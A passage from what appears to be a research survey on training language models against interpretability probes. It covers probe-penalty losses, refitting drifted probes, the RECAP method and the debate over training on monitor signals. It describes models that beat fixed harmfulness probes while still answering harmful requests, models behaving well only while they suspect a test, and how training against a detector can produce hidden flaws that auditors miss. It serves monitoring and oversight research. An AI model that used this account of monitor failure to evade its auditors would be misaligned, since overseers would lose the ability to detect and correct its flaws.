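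The researchers used probes as the only signal about what counted as bad behaviour. At each step, the model wrote answers, and the loss pushed their activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary:

$$p_t = \sum_k \left[z_k(h_t) + 1\right]_+, \qquad \text{loss} = \bar{p} + \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of an answer, and $z_k$ is the score of probe $k$, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_t$ over the tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss once every probe scores it at −1 or below. The last term, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

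In one experiment, the starting models would answer harmful requests. Training with fixed probes reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models would still answer such requests, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers refitted the probes after each model update, harmfulness fell substantially, with little loss of general ability.

They also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes. In one example, the original model wrote an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax, while the trained model challenged the premise.

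New linear probes still worked on the trained models. Their AUC for dishonesty was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training, and their AUC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89. This is good evidence that training on a detector's verdict doesn't always destroy the information an auditor needs.

However, these AUCs come from labelled collections of existing answers. They show that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it processes such answers. An auditor needs a probe that catches the harmful answers the trained model still writes, and those may be the ones that the probes missed during training. A collection of those answers would be a harder test.

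The experiment also shows that a verdict gives a model little information about what to do instead. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas. Many other answers became incoherent, especially those from the Mistral model. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training.

### Keeping an old detector up to date

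Refitting a probe normally requires labelled examples, which may be expensive. The affine map with which Dingeto restored his outdated probes needs none.

To repair a probe, one runs the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and records both sets of activations. About 7,000 pairs were enough to fit the map from the new activations back to the old. The old probe then reads the converted activation:

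$$\text{score} = w \cdot (A h_{\text{new}} + c) + b$$

where $A$ and $c$ are the fitted matrix and constant, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's original weights. Dingeto tried simpler maps to see what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation of the activation space recovered about half the lost accuracy. Corrections along one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while corrections along 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly everything. The drift was therefore more than a simple turn, but it involved far fewer directions than the activation has. Dingeto notes that Duan (2026) independently found the same drift, and the same kind of repair, in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

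An auditor who monitors a model during training should therefore recalibrate the probes on a schedule. Recalibration probably works less well after the model has been trained on the probe's verdict, because an affine map mostly captures how activations have shifted on ordinary text. If the model has changed its activations only in the rare cases where it misbehaves, a few thousand ordinary texts would contain little trace of the change, and the map wouldn't correct for it.

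### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto's RECAP uses detectors to preserve information instead of penalising it. The model and its added classifiers train together on the objective

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\phi$ is the classifiers' weights, $y$ is the known truth about the text, and $w$ sets how much the classifiers' errors count. The important difference from a penalty is the role of $y$. Suppose a classifier reads whether the recent text contains the word "river". A penalty would push its output towards "no" in every case. RECAP pushes it towards "yes" when the word is there and "no" when it isn't, so the model gains nothing by hiding the word.

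Pythia-160M has only 768 numbers in each activation, so keeping more content readable raises its loss more. With 64 chosen words, loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity (a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text). The 95% interval ran from −0.015 to 0.034, so there may be no real increase. With 512 words, loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% in perplexity.

The first attempt with 512 words failed, but the training loss didn't show it. Each word is rare, so the classifiers could get a low loss by always answering "absent". Only a new probe, fitted afterwards, showed that the words hadn't become readable. Giving the rare positive cases more weight solved this.

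Dingeto then replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, chosen to keep the explanation's reconstruction score as high as possible, and tested whether a probe could detect the change. The score barely fell, but on the RECAP model a probe still separated true words from the false substitutes with an AUC of 0.95. On an ordinary version of the model, the AUC was 0.51, close to chance.

Both probes read the activation, which editing the text cannot change. The probe on the ordinary model still failed because the activation didn't hold the words in a readable enough form. Dingeto saw the same limit in the invented stories, using a monitor that flagged a claim only when a confident probe contradicted it. The monitor raised no false alarms, but on an ordinary model it caught only 27 of 733 false claims.

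RECAP was tested on a small model, the content must be chosen in advance, and its classifiers add computation to training, though using them at every tenth training step preserved most of the benefit. A readable word may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto swapped the relevant activations between texts, the behaviour hardly changed. So a fact might stay readable in one place while the model relies on a different representation of it elsewhere.

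For an auditor who cares about hidden motives, the main obstacle is getting a reliable label $y$. Nobody has one for whether a production model suspects it is being tested, whereas it is easy to check whether a text contains "river". Model organisms with planted motives could supply some labels, and it would be worth testing whether readability learned on them extends to motives that arise naturally.

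### Whether to use interpretability in training

Some people think developers should never train on signals like these. The best-known statement of this view is Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the essay's concern is that a model may learn to evade auditors' tools without behaving any better. On this view, a detector is valuable partly because the model has never been trained against it.

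In February 2026, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended research into the practice in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers agree with him that both the benefits and the risks need more experiments. That is a weaker claim than saying developers should already use the practice on their main models.

The case for training on an interpreter's verdict is that outputs can be misleading or expensive to check. A labeller who can't recognise a lie will reward it, and a model that suspects a test may behave well only while the test lasts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for correcting its own false claims. The probes learned to imitate the grades of a language model with web search, and were about 90 times cheaper than that model per graded correction.

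The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, report 58% fewer hallucinations. Only about 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false claims. The rest came from the model revising claims that probes flagged as doubtful during use. Like Cundy and Gleave's detector, the reward probes read the activations of the original model. This prevents the trained model from earning reward by rearranging its own activations, although the model could still learn wording that the probes score too highly.

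An example with invented numbers can show how much an auditor loses if a detector stops being independent. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden flaw, and a detector catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Training on the detector's verdict reduces the share of flawed models to 3%. The developer releases only models that pass.

| Use of the detector | Flawed models | Flaws it catches at the audit | Flawed share of released models |
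|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Training and audit, detector no longer works | 3% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Training and audit, refitted detector works | 3% | 90% | 0.3% |

In the second row, training removed most of the flaws, but more than twice as many flawed models were released as in the first row. In the third row, the released models were safer than in either of the other rows. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether an auditor can still find the flaws that survive training. The experiments with refitted probes are encouraging, but they tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters and properties that researchers could label.

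The first row has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Nine in every hundred models would fail the audit because of a real flaw, and the developer would need another way to fix them. If there isn't one, keeping the detector out of training may only mean that the flaw remains, or that the developer releases the model anyway.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty, and a separate monitor not used in training. The separate monitor should probably be of a different kind from the one used in training. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes, for example, were fitted to different samples from one dataset and all detect the same labelled property in the same layer, so a change that defeats one may well defeat the others.

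It is harder to say what the largest laboratories do. Cundy and Gleave wrote in 2025 that some developers had already built monitors into training, but the monitor they cite as an example read a model's written reasoning, not its activations. The probe experiments described here used open models, so they show what is possible rather than how companies train their products.

Anthropic's account of its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 describes a less direct use of an interpreter. NLA explanations helped researchers trace the unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. Correcting such data uses the interpreter's findings without rewarding the model when the interpreter finds no problem, so it creates much less pressure on the model to evade the interpreter.

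Retraining a model after a bad audit and then auditing it again still favors flaws that the detector misses. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a flaw the detector catches, a 5% chance of producing one it misses, and a 35% chance of producing a sound model. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the released model will be flawed in 5 cases out of 40, or 12.5% of the time, compared with the 5% chance of a missed flaw on a single attempt. This effect is milder than that of training on the verdict directly, because the developer can choose only among the few models produced. Thousands of training steps against a detector can create a hidden form of the flaw that none of those models would have had.
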